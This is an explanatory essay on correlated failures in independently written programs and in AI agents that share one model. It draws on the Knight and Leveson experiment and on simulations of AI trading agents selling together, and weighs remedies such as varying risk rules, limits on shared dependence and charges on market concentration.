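| | Observed | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 702 | 702 |
| Both of two programs fail | 13 | 0.4 |
| At least two of three programs fail | 37 | 1.1 |

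If a vote fails whenever two of the three programs are wrong, voting removes about 95% of failures. That still leaves more than 30 times as many failures as there would be if the programs failed independently.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer once the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

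One possible explanation is that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, and another is that compilers and tests catch unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If the second is right, checking many AI agents with the same tests could leave them with fewer flaws but make those flaws more alike.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Theirs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. They concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the assumption of independence suggests. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Four decades later, Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding tools and found the same pattern.

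Developers also can't test whether their own versions are independent enough for the most demanding uses. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that versions fail independently at very high levels of reliability. By the 3/*N* rule, developers would need to run about 3 billion cases without a joint failure to show with 95% confidence that two versions fail together less than once in a billion cases.

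Two versions can still serve as an alarm. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, where two programs control the flaps and slats on the wings. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects and backup procedures take over. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. A client could have two codebases review every large payment and pause it if they disagree. Evaluators would need to check the comparison and the response to a disagreement, neither of which depends on how the codebases work internally. But the check would miss any mistake that both codebases make, and the arrangement requires a safe way to stop.

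### Several models in one agent

A monoculture can also contain variety. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a single algorithm can always match a set of separate ones by running them all and copying the result. It can often do better because it can use every estimate in every decision.

In their hiring simulations, where averaging all the firms' estimates worked best, the random errors in each estimate were half as large as the spread in ability. With ten independent estimates, averaging reduces the typical error from 0.5 to 0.16. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.48, as trading decisions did in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, averaging reduces it only to 0.36. (The last two error figures are calculated here.)

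Averaging also makes an algorithm harder to game. An applicant who learns how to score well on one component raises the average only slightly, while real improvement raises every component's score. An agent should likewise be harder to attack if the attacker has to fool most of the models inside it.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that combining estimates is practical in hiring, because someone still has to produce each one. One algorithm might use a personality test and another an applicant's social media posts, and each source may add too little to justify the effort of collecting both.

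Part of this objection is weaker for AI agents, because the models already exist as software that a developer can query. But an agent that combines ten models needs roughly ten times as much computation per decision, and its developer needs continued access to rivals' models. An update to any of the ten changes the combined agent, so evaluators may have to check it ten times as often. A flaw in the software that combines the answers would affect every copy.

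### Limiting dependence on one model

Nagaraj and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve system writing in a personal capacity, reach a stricter conclusion. They argue that neither monitoring nor detecting failures afterwards can remove the risk from a shared model, because some harm is irreversible by the time anyone sees it. Reducing that risk requires limiting shared dependence before anything goes wrong. Owners won't limit it enough by themselves, because each ignores the harm its own failure would spread to others.

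Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, tested which measures would work in a simulated stock market where AI agents manage 5% of the total value on behalf of many clients. One model provider serves about 80% of the clients. Prices are based on 33 years of real returns for 20 large American companies. Each agent forms opinions about individual shares and follows automatic risk rules, such as selling when prices become volatile or when a client's losses pass 15%.

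The table shows how each measure changed the damage from joint selling, defined as the market decline the agents caused in the worst 1% of five-day periods.

| Measure | Change in damage |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | +0.2% |
| Much more personalised opinions | +6% |
| Strong random noise in each agent's opinions | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on the agents' total trading once it passes a threshold | −35% |
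| Different risk rules for different clients | −52% |
| Spread trades, capped trading and different risk rules together | −63% |

Changing the providers had no measurable effect because opinions about shares mostly moved money from one company to another. The whole market fell when risk rules required most agents to sell at the same time. The combined measures had no clear cost to clients and reduced the damage by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions.

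The best remedy depended on which selling rule the agents shared. When they all sold in response to volatility, varying the rules reduced the damage by 65%, compared with 19% for spreading trades. When they all sold in response to losses, spreading trades reduced the damage by 34%, while varying the rules had no clear effect.

A developer can keep one codebase but give each copy a slightly different threshold and have copies carry out large sales gradually. Evaluators can check the shared code once over the whole range of settings.

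Variety among providers did matter when an attacker or a faulty data source misled just one of them. Misleading the dominant provider's agents pushed the market down by about 1.05%, while the same error at one of ten equal providers pushed it down by 0.19%. If the error reached all providers, their number made almost no difference.

Kohli's agents follow fixed formulas rather than running on language models, and the result about providers depends partly on that design. In the simulation, the models assess individual shares, and separate rules determine when an agent leaves the market. Real agents might choose their own risk rules, or all decide to sell because of the same news. A dominant model could then cause the joint selling that Kohli attributes to the rules. The simulation therefore doesn't refute Nagaraj and Lee, but it does show that a limit on shared models can miss the main cause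 of a joint failure.

### The case against limits

Hedden and Raghavan report that Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, two critics of monoculture, have proposed making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate hiring or lending.

A limit has a direct cost in extra checks. Suppose no codebase may handle more than 20% of encounters, so the market needs at least five. In the trust game, each additional codebase adds 1.25 times the price of a full check to the total cost of distrust, which includes betrayals and lost profit as well as checks. With a $700,000 check, that is $875,000 per codebase, so four more add $3.5 million. Spread over a million encounters worth $25,000 each to the client, this is $3.50 per encounter and hardly matters. For a million purchases worth $25 each, the same $3.50 takes 14% of the client's gain. A uniform limit would therefore weigh most heavily on small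 transactions, where a single failure does the least harm. (These figures extend the trust game.)

A limit can also push clients from a well-checked agent to a poorly checked one. The limit's benefit may be small, since the correlations measured so far suggest that a second codebase makes total failure only two to four times less likely. If the codebases share training data, a regulator who counts company names will overestimate the variety among them.

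Competition may also restrain monoculture, even without a limit on it. Hedden and Raghavan argue that because firms can gain from independent information, a shared algorithm survives only if it is accurate enough to leave newcomers little to gain. This is a good argument about accuracy, but it is weaker for rare disasters. A client who chooses an unusual agent has to check it alone, while much of the benefit of a more varied market goes to others.

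A charge on shared dependence is more flexible than a ban, because clients who gain most from a common agent can pay to keep it. The regulator must still decide what to charge for, and market share may be the wrong basis. Kohli compared several warning signs across 240 simulated economies, using the first half of each simulation to predict the damage from joint selling in the second half. Concentration among model providers did not predict the damage. A measure based on the agents' total trading, market prices and the effect of trades on prices explained about 56% of the variation in damage.

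Trading platforms could supply the total without revealing any client's trades by summing their encrypted figures and adding a little random noise. Nobody has yet tried the measure on real agents, and Kohli expects regulators would have to recalibrate it once they had real trading data.
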